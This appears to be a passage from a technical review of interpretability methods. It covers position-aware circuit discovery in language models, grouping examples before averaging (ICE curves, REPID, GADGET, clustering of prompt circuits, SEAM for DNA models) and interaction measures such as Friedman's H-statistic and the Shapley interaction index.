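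The formula only works when u and v are at the same position, so Haklay and colleagues' extension, position-aware edge attribution patching (PEAP), adds separate edges for attention between positions. An attention head at position t compares a query vector $q_t$ with a key vector $k_{t'}$ from each position t′ up to and including t. It turns the results into weights that sum to 1, and uses these to average the value vectors $v_{t'}$:

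$$z_t = W_O \sum_{t' \le t} a_{t'}\, v_{t'}, \qquad a = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{q_t \cdot k_1}{\sqrt{d}}, \dots, \frac{q_t \cdot k_t}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

Here d is the length of the key vectors and $W_O$ is a fixed matrix that maps the result into the form later layers read. The head at t therefore depends on position t′ in three ways, and PEAP gives each its own edge:

- For the value edge, it replaces $v_{t'}$ with its counterfactual value and leaves the attention weights alone.
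- For the key edge, it replaces $k_{t'}$ and recomputes the weights.
- For the query edge, it replaces $q_t$, but only in the product with $k_{t'}$, and recomputes the weights.

In each case it multiplies the change in the head's output by the gradient at that output. It computes the head's new output exactly and approximates only the effect on later layers.

For example, suppose a head can attend to two positions, with scaled query–key products of 2 and 0. The weights are then 0.88 and 0.12. If the values are 1 and 0, the head outputs 0.88. Replacing the first value with 0 lowers the output by 0.88. Replacing the first key with one whose product is 0 makes the weights equal and lowers the output by only 0.38. Using a counterfactual query whose product with the first key is −2 lowers the output by 0.76. A single score for the head would combine the effect of the first position's value with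 the effects of the key and query that determined how much the head attended to that position.

Separating positions produces a very large graph. For an IOI prompt, it has about 593,000 edges on average in GPT-2 small and nearly 26 million in Llama-3-8B. Scoring them is still practical, because one backward pass through the model yields all the gradients. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) uses PEAP on models that grade text because grading requires comparing separate stretches of the input, such as a premise and a hypothesis, and a circuit without edges between positions could not represent that comparison.

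With so many scores, more edges can rank near the top by chance, so it matters that Haklay and colleagues searched for circuits on 500 prompts and evaluated them on another 500. They build each circuit backwards from the output at the last token. At each step, they consider the edges leading into components already in the circuit and add the one with the largest absolute score. When the circuit reaches the chosen size, they remove anything with no path back to the input.

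### Smaller circuits on a task with aligned prompts

The first comparison of PEAP with the position-blind method used the Greater-Than task, again in GPT-2 small. A prompt such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" should continue with a number above 41. The counterfactual prompt starts in 1701 instead, so almost any ending is valid. The prompts share one template and differ only in the event and the years, so each token position has the same role throughout the dataset.

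Haklay and colleagues report two forms of faithfulness. Soft faithfulness is the circuit's score as a share of the full model's, like the 87% for Wang and colleagues' circuit. Hard faithfulness is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model predict the same next token. Haklay and colleagues prefer hard faithfulness because it is closer to what the model does.

The position-aware circuits had orders of magnitude fewer edges than the position-blind ones but were about as faithful. Some of this reduction is expected, because a position-blind circuit has to include an edge at all 12 tokens even if it matters at only one, and each copy adds to the circuit's size. But the result does show that the model doesn't need most of those copies, which the position-blind search could not detect.

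### Schemas for inputs of different lengths

Few datasets are so regular. If one prompt mentions a "war" and another the "Black Plague", the tokens after the event no longer line up, and an average for the fifth token combines words with different roles. Earlier automatic methods that kept positions separate mostly avoided this problem by using a single template.

Haklay and colleagues' solution is a schema, a list of labelled spans that appear in the same order in every prompt and together cover all of it. Their hand-written schema for IOI prompts in the ABBA order has nine spans. Each name in the Mary and John example has its own span, while "to the store," and "gave a drink" are longer ones. An edge now runs between spans, and its score is

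$$g_S(e) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{x \in D}\ \sum_{e' \in f_x(e)} g_x(e')$$

where D is the dataset and $f_x(e)$ is the set of token-level edges in prompt x that fall within the two spans. To test a circuit, they convert each edge back into all the token-level edges it stands for.

A schema still adds up scores within each span, and because the inner sum is signed, positive and negative scores can cancel. For example, an edge that scores +1 at "to", −1 at "store" and 0 at the other tokens gets 0 for the span "to the store,". If an edge is included in the circuit, it is included at every token in the span, even where it has no effect. Cancellation and overestimation can therefore still occur, but over a few tokens instead of the whole prompt. The outer average can also cancel effects that differ in sign between prompts.

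The fixed order of spans is another limit. A schema for both ABBA and BABA prompts would have to put the first two names into one span, which would mix signals that the circuit has to distinguish. Haklay and colleagues instead wrote two schemas and treated the two orders as separate datasets. For WinoBias, a test of gender bias in how models interpret pronouns, they used eight datasets.

With schemas, position-aware circuits reached high hard faithfulness at much smaller sizes than position-blind circuits on IOI in both models and on WinoBias in Llama-3-8B. For WinoBias, Haklay and colleagues used prompts on which the full model gives the biased, wrong answer, such as taking "she" to mean the nurse when the sentence is about the doctor. Small circuits often gave the correct answer instead, so soft faithfulness fell sharply before it rose with circuit size. The fall was steeper when the search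 separated positions, which means that the edges with the highest scores at individual positions did not reproduce the biased behaviour on their own. Haklay and colleagues suggest that some components support both answers, and that the balance between them emerges only in a larger circuit.

### Letting a language model write the schema

Writing schemas by hand takes time and some knowledge of the task, so Haklay and colleagues also had a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, write them. It proposed a schema for each of three groups of five prompts, merged the three, and then assigned the tokens of every prompt to spans. If it failed on 20% or more of the sample prompts, it started again.

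In a second version, it also received a mask, based on a gradient-times-input saliency map, marking the tokens that mattered most to the model under study. It was instructed to give a token its own span if the mask marked tokens with that role in many prompts. The grouping therefore depended on the model's computation as well as on grammar and meaning.

Haklay and colleagues used the best of three runs for each setting. In those runs, Claude's token assignments were valid (every token in exactly one span, with the spans in order) for 92.4% to 100% of prompts, depending on the task and version, and agreed with a person's for 81.5% to 100% of spans. Validity in a single run could be as low as 48.1%, so a person still has to check the output, or the procedure at least has to be able to reject it.

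Circuits from the schemas made with masks were about as faithful as circuits from hand-written schemas. They were slightly better on IOI in Llama-3-8B, perhaps because the hand-written schema came from research on GPT-2 small. However, the differences between schemas in that model were not clear across repeated runs. All the schemas did better than ignoring position.

In the Greater-Than task, a poor choice of span made small circuits less faithful. Without the mask, Claude put all four digits of the starting year into one span. With the mask, it separated the first two digits from the last two, as the human schema did. Only the last two digits differ between the original and counterfactual prompts, and they determine which answers are valid. The circuit from the four-digit span was less faithful only at small sizes, and the difference disappeared as the circuit grew. Haklay and colleagues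 have no general rule for choosing good spans, and they do not think there is a single correct schema to compare against.

### Why little attribution can cancel while the ranking changes a lot

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* provides a useful comparison from a copying task. The model reads five random words, a target word, ten distractors and the same five words again, and should then produce the target. The main experiment compares circuits for rare and common words, using one keep-or-drop decision per edge for all positions. To check what this leaves out, the paper also recomputes the scores separately at each position in five Pythia models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Across all 75 runs, summing the signed scores across positions kept 87–93% of the total absolute attribution.

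This small loss is compatible with Haklay and colleagues' finding that about 17% of the top edges change. A few large edges dominate the total, while the ranking depends on comparisons between edges with similar scores, where a small loss can reverse the order. Suppose one edge scores 80 at a single position, a second scores 6 and −5 at two positions, and a third scores 5 and 5. The absolute scores add up to 101 and the signed sums to 91, so summing keeps 90% of the total. But the top two edges are the first and second by absolute score and the first and third by signed sum, so half of the list changes. Conversely, if cancellation removed 40% of every edge's score, the ranking would stay the same.

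Scores also had less opportunity to cancel in the copying task. The original and corrupted prompts differ only in the five repeated words at the end, so every earlier position has a score of exactly zero. The last position holds 64–74% of the attribution. In Haklay and colleagues' IOI prompts, the counterfactual changes the first name, so activations can differ at every token from that name onward. The 7–13% loss is therefore a poor guide to tasks in which a model uses many parts of its input. Researchers checking whether cancellation has affected a circuit should compare the rankings as well as the totals.

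The position-by-position scores also revealed a small difference that the single score per edge had hidden. When two circuits shared an edge but one circuit was for rarer words, they distributed the edge's attribution differently over the five positions. The shift was only one to two percentage points larger than between repeated runs on words of similar frequency, but it was statistically significant in all five models (p ≤ 0.0011). The authors didn't test circuits that keep an edge at some positions and drop it at others, so it is unknown whether the shift affects what the circuits do.

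### Searching by position and summing afterwards

Full position-by-position graphs are hard to read, and researchers often want to know which components take part rather than where. *DifFRACT* (2026) traces circuits in image-generating models, and its graphs can have around ten thousand nodes because each feature (a learned direction in activation space) appears once for every image position where it contributes. To simplify the graph, *DifFRACT* first builds it with positions separate, then adds up each feature's signed scores over positions. If it summed first, a feature whose contributions cancel would never enter the graph. Summing afterwards can still leave such a feature with a misleadingly weak connection, so *DifFRACT* also keeps a map of where each feature was active.

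Researchers can avoid the problem when they know in advance which position matters. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) studies how language models make a verb agree with its subject. It intervenes on attention heads only at the position where the model predicts the verb, and scores neurons only at the token positions relevant to each analysis. This takes little compute and is easy to interpret, but it can't detect an effect at a position the researchers didn't include.

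### Motif positions in DNA models

The same choice arises when researchers insert a motif into DNA sequences. *TSPTFBS 2.0* averages over five insertion points, at the 70th, 170th, 270th, 370th and 470th letters. The aim was to test whether a motif is enough to raise predicted binding in an arbitrary context, and averaging over several positions is a reasonable way to do that.

But the average may be a poor measure of the motif's strength. The training examples of bound DNA extend 250 letters on either side of the middle or highest point of the binding signal, so a protein's main motif will often lie near the centre. If a network had learned to respond to the motif only there, only the insertion at the 270th letter would have an effect, and the average would be a fifth of that effect. A weaker motif that worked anywhere could then rank higher, just as edges with small effects at many tokens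 do.

*Modeling chromatin state from sequence across angiosperms using recurrent convolutional neural networks* scores each position separately. Its networks predict, from 600 letters of plant DNA, whether a region is accessible (open enough for proteins to reach) or whether it lacks methylation, a chemical mark on DNA. Its positional global importance analysis inserts a motif at every possible position in both orientations, using 1,000 generated backgrounds for each combination. For a ten-letter motif this takes about 1.2 million predictions, compared with 5,000 for five insertion points.

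For accessibility in *Arabidopsis*, a small plant often used in biology experiments, the three highest-ranked motifs had clearly larger effects near the centre of the sequence. The networks for maize and methylation were less consistent. Nearly everywhere, the effect also rose and fell in a sawtooth pattern as the motif moved along the sequence. Averaging over a handful of positions would have hidden both patterns, and the result would have depended partly on where the insertion points fell on the sawtooth.

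Neither pattern is necessarily biological. Each training sequence was centred on the midpoint of an accessible region, but real regions differ in length. Motifs near the middle therefore line up across sequences, while those near the edges do not, which makes central effects easier for a network to learn. Schemas address the same alignment problem in text. The sawtooth might reflect which side of the DNA helix a protein binds to, or it might be an artefact of how the network pools information from neighbouring positions. Some motifs also had stronger effects in one orientation, although biologists know that enhancers (stretches of DNA that boost a gene's activity) work in either. Separate scores show how the network's response varies with position, but explaining the variation requires further experiments.

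The paper ranks each motif by its highest average effect at any position. This gives full credit to a motif that acts in only one place, but it favours motifs with a tall sawtooth, and a motif that only lowers the prediction can't rank highly. The paper describes this measure as a rough estimate and says that other rules may suit other purposes.

Even the full profile averages over 1,000 backgrounds at each position, so effects that differ in sign between backgrounds can still cancel.

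## The case for grouping examples before averaging

The same pattern at the same position can affect the output differently in two inputs. Tabular data, such as records of patients or passengers, has no positions to sort by, and the effect of one column can depend on the values in the others. One response is to group examples in which the effect is similar, then average within each group. Researchers developed this idea for models of tabular data, and some now apply it to language models and models of regulatory DNA.

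### The curves behind a partial dependence plot

A partial dependence plot shows how a model's average prediction changes with one feature. To draw it, a researcher sets that feature to the same value in every row of the data, leaves the other columns alone, averages the predictions, and repeats this over a range of values. Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2014), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, proposed drawing a separate curve for each row instead. An individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve is the prediction for row i as a function of the chosen feature x, with the row's other values $c_i$ held fixed. The partial dependence plot is the mean of these curves:

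$$\mathrm{PD}(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(x, c_i)$$

Their simulated example shows what the mean can hide. The outcome is

$$Y = 0.2X_1 - 5X_2 + 10X_2\,[X_3 \ge 0] + \text{noise}$$

where the bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and each feature is spread evenly between −1 and 1. The slope of X₂ is therefore +5 in half of the rows and −5 in the other half. Leaving out the noise and the small X₁ term, the curves are:

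| | X₂ = −1 | X₂ = 0 | X₂ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row with X₃ ≥ 0 | −5 | 0 | 5 |
| Row with X₃ < 0 | 5 | 0 | −5 |
| Mean | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Goldstein and colleagues fitted a model made of many small decision trees to 1,000 such rows. Its partial dependence plot for X₂ was nearly flat, but the ICE curves formed a clear cross.

If a feature doesn't interact with any other, its ICE curves all have the same shape and differ only in height. Curves with different shapes therefore show that the model contains an interaction. Large differences in height can make the shapes hard to compare, so Goldstein and colleagues also plot the curves shifted to start from a common point.

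They applied this to a clinical trial in which 156 patients with depression received either cognitive therapy or the drug paroxetine. The model's partial dependence on treatment was flat. For individual patients, however, changing the treatment changed the predicted depression score by between −3 and +3 points, a clinically important range. The model generally predicted that married patients would do better with therapy and unmarried patients with the drug.

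With so few patients and 37 other features, a flexible model might have fitted these differences by chance. Goldstein and colleagues checked this with a lineup. They generated 19 artificial datasets in which treatment had the same effect on everyone, refitted the model to each, and placed the real plot among the 19 resulting plots. A viewer guessing at random would pick the real plot 1 time in 20. Goldstein and colleagues judged that the real plot clearly stood out for the depression data, but that a similar test on wine ratings gave only modest evidence of an interaction.

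ICE curves show that an effect varies, but not which feature is responsible. The researcher can colour the curves by one candidate feature at a time, but this becomes tedious with 37 candidates. *RHALE* (Gkolemis, Dalamagas and colleagues, 2023) reports the standard deviation of the effect beside its average. In the example above, a standard deviation of 5 shows that X₂ has an effect despite its average slope of 0. Like ICE curves, however, the standard deviation doesn't identify the feature responsible for the variation.

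Gkolemis and colleagues measure individual effects as derivatives, and for X₃ the mean and standard deviation of these derivatives are both zero. They conclude that X₃ is not related to the output, which is misleading. In a row where X₂ is 0.8, moving X₃ from just below zero to just above it raises the output by 8. The derivative is zero on both sides of this jump, so the method misses the feature that determines whether increasing X₂ raises or lowers the output.

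### Finding the groups with a decision tree

Herbinger, Bischl and Casalicchio (2022), in *REPID*, automate the search for the responsible features. Their method builds a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the features, as follows:

1. Compute the ICE curves for the feature of interest and subtract each curve's own mean, so that only differences in shape remain.
2. Measure how much the curves differ by adding up the squared distances between each curve and the average curve, over a grid of values.
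3. For every other feature and every possible cut-off, divide the rows in two and add up this measure for the two halves.
4. Keep the division with the smallest total, then repeat the search within each half.

For example, suppose four rows from the table above have two rising curves and two falling ones. Their squared distances from the average curve add up to 100 at X₂ = −1, 0 at X₂ = 0 and 100 at X₂ = 1, for a total of 200. Dividing the rows by the sign of X₃ and averaging within each group reduces the total to 0. Putting one rising and one falling curve in each group leaves it at 200. This applies the earlier division of variance within and between contexts to whole curves, but here the tree also searches for the contexts.

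Herbinger and colleagues tested this on simulated data with six features. The slope of one feature, x₂, was −8, 0, 8 or 16, depending on two others. The tree split first on the feature with the larger influence, which removed 83.5% of the variation in shape, and then on the other, which removed a further 14%. In the true function these shares are 80% and 20%, so the tree split on the right features in the right order, and it never split on the three irrelevant ones.

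Grouping works less neatly on real data. In a model of survival on the Titanic, the average predicted chance of survival falls with age until about 20 and then levels off. The tree divided the 891 passengers mainly by sex, class and fare. The predicted chance drops steeply between infancy and the twenties for men in the middle and lower classes, but is high at every age for women in the higher classes or with expensive tickets. Grouping removed 64% of the variation in the shape of the age curves, leaving 36% within groups. A deeper tree would remove more but produce more plots to interpret, so the user has to decide when to stop splitting.

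An earlier method, VINE, reverses this order by first clustering ICE curves with similar slopes and then looking for a rule that describes each cluster. In the REPID simulation, VINE divided the curves sensibly when set to find two clusters. When set to find five, it merged them into three, two of which still contained curves with clearly different shapes. The rules for different clusters can also overlap. The simulation is a single example, and it comes from the paper that proposed the competing method. But the difference in approach matters for language models too, because a tree can find only groups that a short rule describes. Clustering can find any group, but researchers may be unable to say what its members have in common.

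### Other effect plots and the bike-rental example

Like SHAP, partial dependence plots, and therefore REPID, can run the model on combinations of values that never occur, such as a summer temperature in January. Accumulated local effects (ALE) plots avoid most of this problem. They use only rows whose feature value is already close to the one in question, measure how the prediction changes over a short interval, and add up the average changes.

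*Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (Herbinger, Wright and colleagues, 2023) extends the tree search to ALE plots and plots of SHAP scores, and calls the general method GADGET. GADGET can also find one set of groups for several features at once. It works with any measure of individual effects that contains only the feature's own effect and its interactions, because differences within a group can then come only from interactions.

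The choice of plot matters most when features are strongly correlated. In a simulation with a correlation of 0.9 and a neural network as the model, GADGET split first on the correct feature in all 30 repetitions with ALE, but in only 70% of them with partial dependence.

SHAP scores have a different problem, because each score already contains an average over the whole dataset. In another simulation, with interactions among up to four features, GADGET made a second level of splits in about 90% of repetitions when it recalculated the SHAP scores within each new group, but in only 10% when it kept the original scores. Researchers who group existing scores can therefore miss structure that they would find by recalculating the scores within each group.

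In the clearest example from real data, Herbinger and colleagues trained a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) to predict hourly rentals in a bike-share system in 2011 and 2012 from ten features describing the time, the weather and the users. Averaged over all days, the effect of the hour combines two opposite patterns. On working days, predicted rentals peak at rush hour and fall around noon and in the afternoon. On non-working days, the trend is reversed. GADGET split the data once, into working and non-working days, which removed 88% of the interaction-related variation in the effects of hour and working day. This split is predictable from commuting habits, which makes it a good test of the method.

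Before the search, Herbinger and colleagues used a check called PINT to choose which features to include. PINT shuffles the outcomes among the rows, refits the model, and measures how much each feature's effect varies between rows. Any variation that remains must come from noise or from correlations between features. After 200 repetitions, PINT keeps a feature only if its effect varied more in the original model than in 95% of the refitted ones. In one simulation, a feature was nearly a copy of another that took part in an interaction. GADGET also split on the copy unless PINT had removed it first.

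In the bike data, only the hour and the working-day feature passed the PINT test. But when Herbinger and colleagues also let the tree use temperature, it split the working days by temperature, which removed a further 15% of the variation in the effect of the hour. PINT tests whether the effect of temperature varies, so a feature can fail the test and still help to explain why another feature's effect varies.

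Grouping can also reveal racial disparities in a model's predictions that an average understates. Herbinger and colleagues trained a model to reproduce risk ratings from COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. On average, the model predicted a slightly higher risk for African-American than for white defendants. GADGET divided the 3,373 defendants into four groups by age and number of prior crimes. The difference was larger in two of these groups: defendants over 32 with more prior crimes, and younger defendants with few. These results describe the imitation model, and COMPAS itself may behave differently.

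### One circuit for two tasks

Automatic searches for circuits usually score every edge on every prompt, average the scores over the dataset and keep the highest-ranked edges. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, point out that this procedure assumes the model handles all the prompts the same way. The procedure doesn't test that assumption and can return only one circuit.

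To see what happens when the assumption is false, they mixed prompts from two tasks and searched for a circuit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One task was arithmetic, with prompts such as "10 + 50 =". The other was entity binding, where the model reads that the medicine is in box D and the rose is in box C, and must say what box D contains. Each search used 600 prompts, either all from one task or half from each, and kept the top 5% of edges. They measured each circuit's faithfulness on 200 new prompts per task. A score of 1 means the circuit matches the full model, and 0 means it does no better than a model in which every component has its activation from the counterfactual prompt.

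| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on arithmetic | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuit for each task fails on the other task, but the circuit from the mixture works on both. High faithfulness therefore does not show that a circuit represents a single mechanism. The mixed circuit is essentially a combination of parts from the other two. Of its edges, 28% appear in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the arithmetic circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit and 2% in neither.

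This circuit contains only 43% of the arithmetic circuit's edges but does equally well on arithmetic. So more than half of the arithmetic circuit's edges must either be unnecessary for this score or have substitutes. A search that keeps a fixed 5% of edges could easily include a second mechanism.

Averaging can obscure context dependence even when positive and negative scores don't cancel. If an edge scores 10 on every arithmetic prompt and 0 on every entity-binding prompt, its average over an equal mixture is 5, which may be high enough for the search to keep it. If only one prompt in 20 is arithmetic, its average is 0.5 and the search will probably drop it. Averaging can therefore merge two common mechanisms into one circuit and miss a rare one.

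Rai and colleagues also found that a circuit for one variant of a task often fails on other variants. An ordinary dataset for a single task may therefore contain a mixture too, though a less obvious one than the artificial mixture of sums and boxes.

### Clustering prompts by their edge scores

Data-driven circuit discovery, the proposed solution, sorts prompts into groups before averaging, then runs an existing search on each group to find a separate circuit for it. The tested version first scores every edge for each prompt, about ten thousand edges for GPT-2 small and a million for Llama. It then records whether each edge belongs to the smallest set that makes up 99% of the prompt's total absolute attribution. It compresses these yes-or-no lists to 20 numbers per prompt and groups similar prompts with k-means, a standard algorithm that divides data into a chosen number of clusters.

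Rai and colleagues tried this on a mixture of IOI prompts and sequence-completion prompts, in which GPT-2 small has to continue a repeated list of names. Without any task labels, the procedure produced seven clusters, each containing prompts from only one task. The circuits from the sequence clusters were highly faithful on sequence prompts and scored near zero on almost all IOI prompts, while the IOI circuits showed the reverse pattern. When the prompts were instead divided at random into the same number of groups, all the circuits worked on both tasks, so the clusters reflected a real difference between the prompts.

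However, the yes-or-no step discards the sign of each score. An edge that helps on half of the prompts and hurts on the other half is marked "yes" on all of them, so its scores can still cancel within a cluster. This version of the method is better suited to finding prompts that use different edges than to finding prompts on which the same edges have opposite effects.

### Tracing a circuit for each prompt

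Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, avoid averaging over prompts altogether. Their method, ACC++, traces a circuit for a single prompt from one run of the model, without patching or a counterfactual prompt. It works by explaining why each attention head attends where it does. The match between the query at token d and the key at token s (before the softmax) depends on the activations $x_d$ and $x_s$ at the two tokens and on a fixed matrix Ω. A standard decomposition of Ω splits the match into a sum over pairs of directions $u_k$ and $v_k$:

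$$x_d^\top \Omega\, x_s = \sum_k \sigma_k\,(x_d^\top u_k)(v_k^\top x_s)$$

Each activation is a sum of the outputs of earlier components, so the match can be split further into contributions, each from one component along one direction. ACC++ uses integrated gradients to rank these contributions by their effect on the attention weight, then removes them in order until the weight falls below a threshold. The removed contributions, called signals, become edges in the circuit. ACC++ starts from the components that directly affect the answer's logit and repeats the process backwards through the model.

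Franco and colleagues traced a circuit for every IOI prompt that the model answered correctly. To compare two circuits, they divided the number of signals the circuits shared by the number that appeared in either, and subtracted the result from 1. Two circuits with 100 signals each, 50 of them shared, would have a distance of 1 − 50/150, or 0.67. They then clustered the circuits using this distance.

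In GPT-2 small, the circuits split cleanly into two clusters, one for each order of the names. The 15 sentence templates made no clear difference. In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, the circuits formed many small clusters that followed the wording. The clustering didn't use the name order or the template, so the match is unlikely to be due to chance. This supports treating the two name orders as separate datasets, as Haklay and colleagues did, at least for GPT-2 small. But the Pythia-160M result shows that a grouping that suits one model may not suit another.

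Head 9 in layer 9, a name-mover head, appears in both clusters but receives very different signals in each. When the repeated name comes first, as in "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four earlier heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a pair, and the name mover attends to that mark. When the answer comes first, the head lacks this cue and relies on more general signals about parallel structure. A circuit that listed only components would not show this difference.

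This explanation is less certain than the clusters. It is based on one representative circuit from each cluster, the one closest on average to the others, and on descriptions of the signals written by a language model. In a separate test, 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small had descriptions that matched contexts where the signal was strong more closely than they matched random contexts. ACC++ also doesn't trace what caused the feedforward layers (the parts of a transformer between the attention layers) to produce a signal, and Franco and colleagues set its threshold by a rule of thumb.

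They also traced IOI circuits in mGPT, a multilingual model, for prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese. The circuits clustered first by name order and then, within each order, by language. Context can have several levels, and the number of groups a researcher reports depends on which level they use to separate the clusters.

### Mutated copies of one DNA sequence

Saliency maps of DNA are hard to cluster because the same motif can appear at different positions in different sequences. One established approach clusters short pieces cut from the maps, but this loses the arrangement of the motifs. In *Uncovering the Mechanistic Landscape of Regulatory DNA with Deep Learning* (2025), Seitz, McCandlish and colleagues keep whole maps aligned by using mutated copies of a single sequence. Their method, SEAM, typically makes 100,000 copies, each with about 10% of its letters changed at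 random. It computes a saliency map for each copy, clusters the maps and averages them within each cluster.

To find what the sequences in a cluster have in common, SEAM then measures the entropy of the letters at each position. With a 10% mutation rate, a position that doesn't matter has an entropy of about 0.63 bits. A value near 0 means that nearly every copy in the cluster has the same letter there, so the position is essential to whatever defines the cluster. A value well above 0.63 means that mutations have destroyed a motif in the cluster's copies.

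Seitz and colleagues applied this to DeepSTARR, a network that predicts enhancer activity in fruit-fly cells. In one cluster, every copy had the same single-letter mutation. It turned a binding site for AP-1, which activates genes, into a site for TTK, which represses them, and the predicted activity fell sharply. In another cluster, two mutations had moved the AP-1 site three letters to the right, and the predicted activity changed little.

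An average over all the copies would have hidden both. If the three possible replacement letters are equally likely, a particular single-letter mutation occurs in about 3,300 of the 100,000 copies, and a particular pair of mutations in only about 110. This is also why the method needs so many copies.

Some of the attribution barely changed between clusters. Seitz and colleagues separate this diffuse "background" from the motifs, which mutations readily disrupt. At one human promoter, the background followed the share of G and C letters and was very similar in networks trained on two different laboratory measurements of DNA accessibility. Subtracting it made the motifs easier to see. Averaging over all the copies is appropriate for the background, but clustering was needed to identify it.

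SEAM describes only sequences similar to the one it starts from, so its results may not apply to other sequences. For example, a mutation that creates a repressor site in one enhancer may have no effect in another.

### Whether the groups exist

Clustering algorithms return groups whether or not the data contain any, and the results can look convincing. In an example that Herbinger and colleagues use to introduce GADGET, the slope of one feature is 1 + x₂, where x₂ is spread evenly between −1 and 1, so the slopes range smoothly from 0 to 2. Splitting the rows at x₂ = 0 removes 75% of the variance in slope, and splitting them into four equal groups removes 94%, even though there are no gaps between the slopes. The groups are a useful summary of the function, but it would be wrong to say that the model has two or four mechanisms. The 88% in the bike-rental example is more persuasive mainly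 because a day is either a working day or not.

Rai and colleagues accept that a cluster doesn't establish a mechanism, so they treat each cluster as a hypothesis. They test it by finding a circuit for the cluster and checking which held-out prompts that circuit explains. If the clusters reflect different mechanisms, each circuit should work on some prompts and fail on others, and circuits from random groups should not show the same pattern.

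Within single tasks, this test gave mixed results. Rai and colleagues first examined seven pairs of variants in which neither variant's circuit worked on the other. The clusters largely separated the variants in all seven pairs, but the circuits showed a clear division in only four and a weaker one in a fifth. Random groups also showed a division in two of the seven, so a division alone is not strong evidence. For the other 129 pairs, the clusters were not consistently better than random groups. Because their automatic rule produced too many clusters, Rai and colleagues also set the number of clusters to the number of variants, which a researcher with an unlabelled dataset would not know.

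The reply is still reasonable, since a test that clusters can fail is more informative than one they always pass. But so far it supports the method mainly where the differences are large. Agreement with information that the clustering did not use, such as the order of the names in an IOI prompt, is better evidence than a tidy set of clusters. Researchers need such evidence more when they try many groupings, because some will fit by chance.

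Even a real cluster may be hard to use. GADGET's tree can assign a new hour of bike rentals to a group based on whether it falls on a working day, but for language models, Rai and colleagues leave open how to assign a new prompt to a cluster and how to handle clusters that nobody can describe.

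## The case for measuring interactions between input patterns

Grouping examples still produces scores for one pattern at a time. If a pattern's effect depends on which other patterns are present, researchers can score the pair or group instead. This score, the interaction contrast, doesn't depend on how often the other patterns occur in the data, as an average effect does. Each score also applies to a specific pair or group, so researchers don't have to work out afterwards what the examples in a cluster have in common.

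But real inputs contain more than two patterns, and the contrast for one pair may depend on a third pattern. Most interaction scores average over everything outside the pair, so they can hide context dependence in the same way as the averages they were meant to replace.

### Friedman's H-statistic

The H-statistic is a widely known measure of interaction in models of tabular data. Friedman and Popescu (2008), in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*, built it from partial dependence. Let $F_j(x_j)$ be the partial dependence curve for feature j, and let $F_{jk}(x_j, x_k)$ be the average prediction after setting both j and k. Shift each function so that its mean over the data is zero. If the two features don't interact, $F_{jk}$ is simply $F_j + F_k$. The statistic is the share of the variance of $F_{jk}$ that this sum misses:

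$$H_{jk}^2 = \frac{\sum_i \big[F_{jk}(x_{ij}, x_{ik}) - F_j(x_{ij}) - F_k(x_{ik})\big]^2}{\sum_i F_{jk}(x_{ij}, x_{ik})^2}$$

where i runs over the rows. In Goldstein and colleagues' simulated example, where the sign of X₃ reverses the effect of X₂, the separate curves for the two features are both flat, so they explain none of the joint effect and H² is 1.

Because H² is a ratio, it is unreliable for features that hardly matter. *A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure* (2018) reports a simulation in which x₁ and x₂ interact. The H-statistic missed that pair and gave its highest scores to two pairs of features that have no effect. This is probably because the numerator and denominator are both close to zero for such pairs, so noise determines the result. Friedman and Popescu recommend testing only features that matter overall, which should have excluded these pairs.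 They also suggest dividing by the variance of the model's predictions to find influential interactions.

A model can also contain an interaction that doesn't exist in the process it models. If x₁ and x₂ are nearly identical in the training data, x₁² and x₁x₂ fit the data almost equally well, but only x₁x₂ is an interaction. Friedman and Popescu therefore compare H with its values on artificial datasets that have no interactions. They fit a model without interactions, add its shuffled errors to its predictions, and refit the full model to the result. Herbinger and colleagues object that it is unclear which values of H count as high, and this comparison partly answers them. They also object that H, like the partial dependence plot, relies on combinations of input values that may never occur, a problem the comparison doesn't solve.

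The pairwise statistic can also miss interactions among three or more features, because $F_{jk}$ averages over all the other features. Suppose the output is x₁x₂x₃ and each feature is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Averaging over x₃ makes $F_{12}$ zero everywhere, so the pairwise statistic detects no interaction between x₁ and x₂, and the same holds for the other pairs. Friedman and Popescu have a three-way version that would detect this interaction, and another statistic that tests whether a feature interacts with any others. But they propose looking for three-way interactions only among features that already interact in pairs. In this example, that procedure would show that each feature interacts with something but would find no pairs to test for a three-way interaction.

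### The Shapley interaction index

The Shapley interaction index extends the Shapley value to pairs of features in a single prediction. Let v(T) be the output when only the features in the set T are present. Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, write the contrast between features i and j in the context T as

$$\Delta_{ij}v(T) = v(T \cup \{i,j\}) - v(T \cup \{i\}) - v(T \cup \{j\}) + v(T)$$

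This is the four-run interaction contrast with the features in T switched on in all four runs. The index is a weighted average over every possible context:

$$I_{ij} = \sum_{T} \frac{|T|!\,(d-|T|-2)!}{(d-1)!}\,\Delta_{ij}v(T)$$

where d is the number of features, |T| is the number in T, and T runs over all sets that exclude i and j. The weights sum to 1, and each size of context gets the same total weight. With three features there are only two contexts, the third feature absent or present, and each gets a weight of ½.

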